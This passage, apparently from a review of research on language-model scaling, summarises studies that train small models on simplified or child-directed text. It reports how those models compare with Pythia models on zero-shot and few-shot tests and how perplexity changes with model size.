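Two years before the OLMo experiments, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, tried to lower the size at which abilities appear by making the whole language simpler. They kept passages made up almost entirely of 21,036 words from speech directed at children, plus numbers and symbols, and trained models with 1 million to 165 million parameters on them. They then compared the two largest with ordinary models on eight tests of grammar, reasoning and other abilities, without giving any worked examples:

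| Model | Average on the original tests | Average on questions with simple words |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 165M | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Guessing | 0.45 | – |

The 165M model slightly outperformed a model six times its size on simple questions, but not on the original tests. This suggests that it traded rarer vocabulary for better performance on common words.

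The small model's lead over Pythia-1B is fragile because it depends on one test of whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 0.79 on it and Pythia-1B scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Without that test, Pythia-1B leads 0.63 to 0.62. Pythia-1B also did better on grammar and on science questions.

Simpler text didn't help with every ability. The 165M model's average score on seven of the tests fell from 0.62 with no worked examples in the prompt to 0.54 with four. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt may require a larger model, even in a simplified language.

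*Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared human-written and simplified text for pretraining models of 28 million to 500 million parameters. As the models got smaller, perplexity (the exponential of the loss in nats) rose faster on the human-written text, and especially sharply at 28 million parameters. Part of this difference could come from comparing absolute increases, since a 0.5-nat rise in loss adds 6.5 to a perplexity of 10 but 13 to a perplexity of 20. On tests of language understanding, the choice of text made little difference at any size.

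Simplifying a whole corpus changes its vocabulary, subjects and passage length at once, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. Inserting a single task at a controlled frequency avoids this problem and gives much clearer evidence that the model size at which a skill appears depends on the data.
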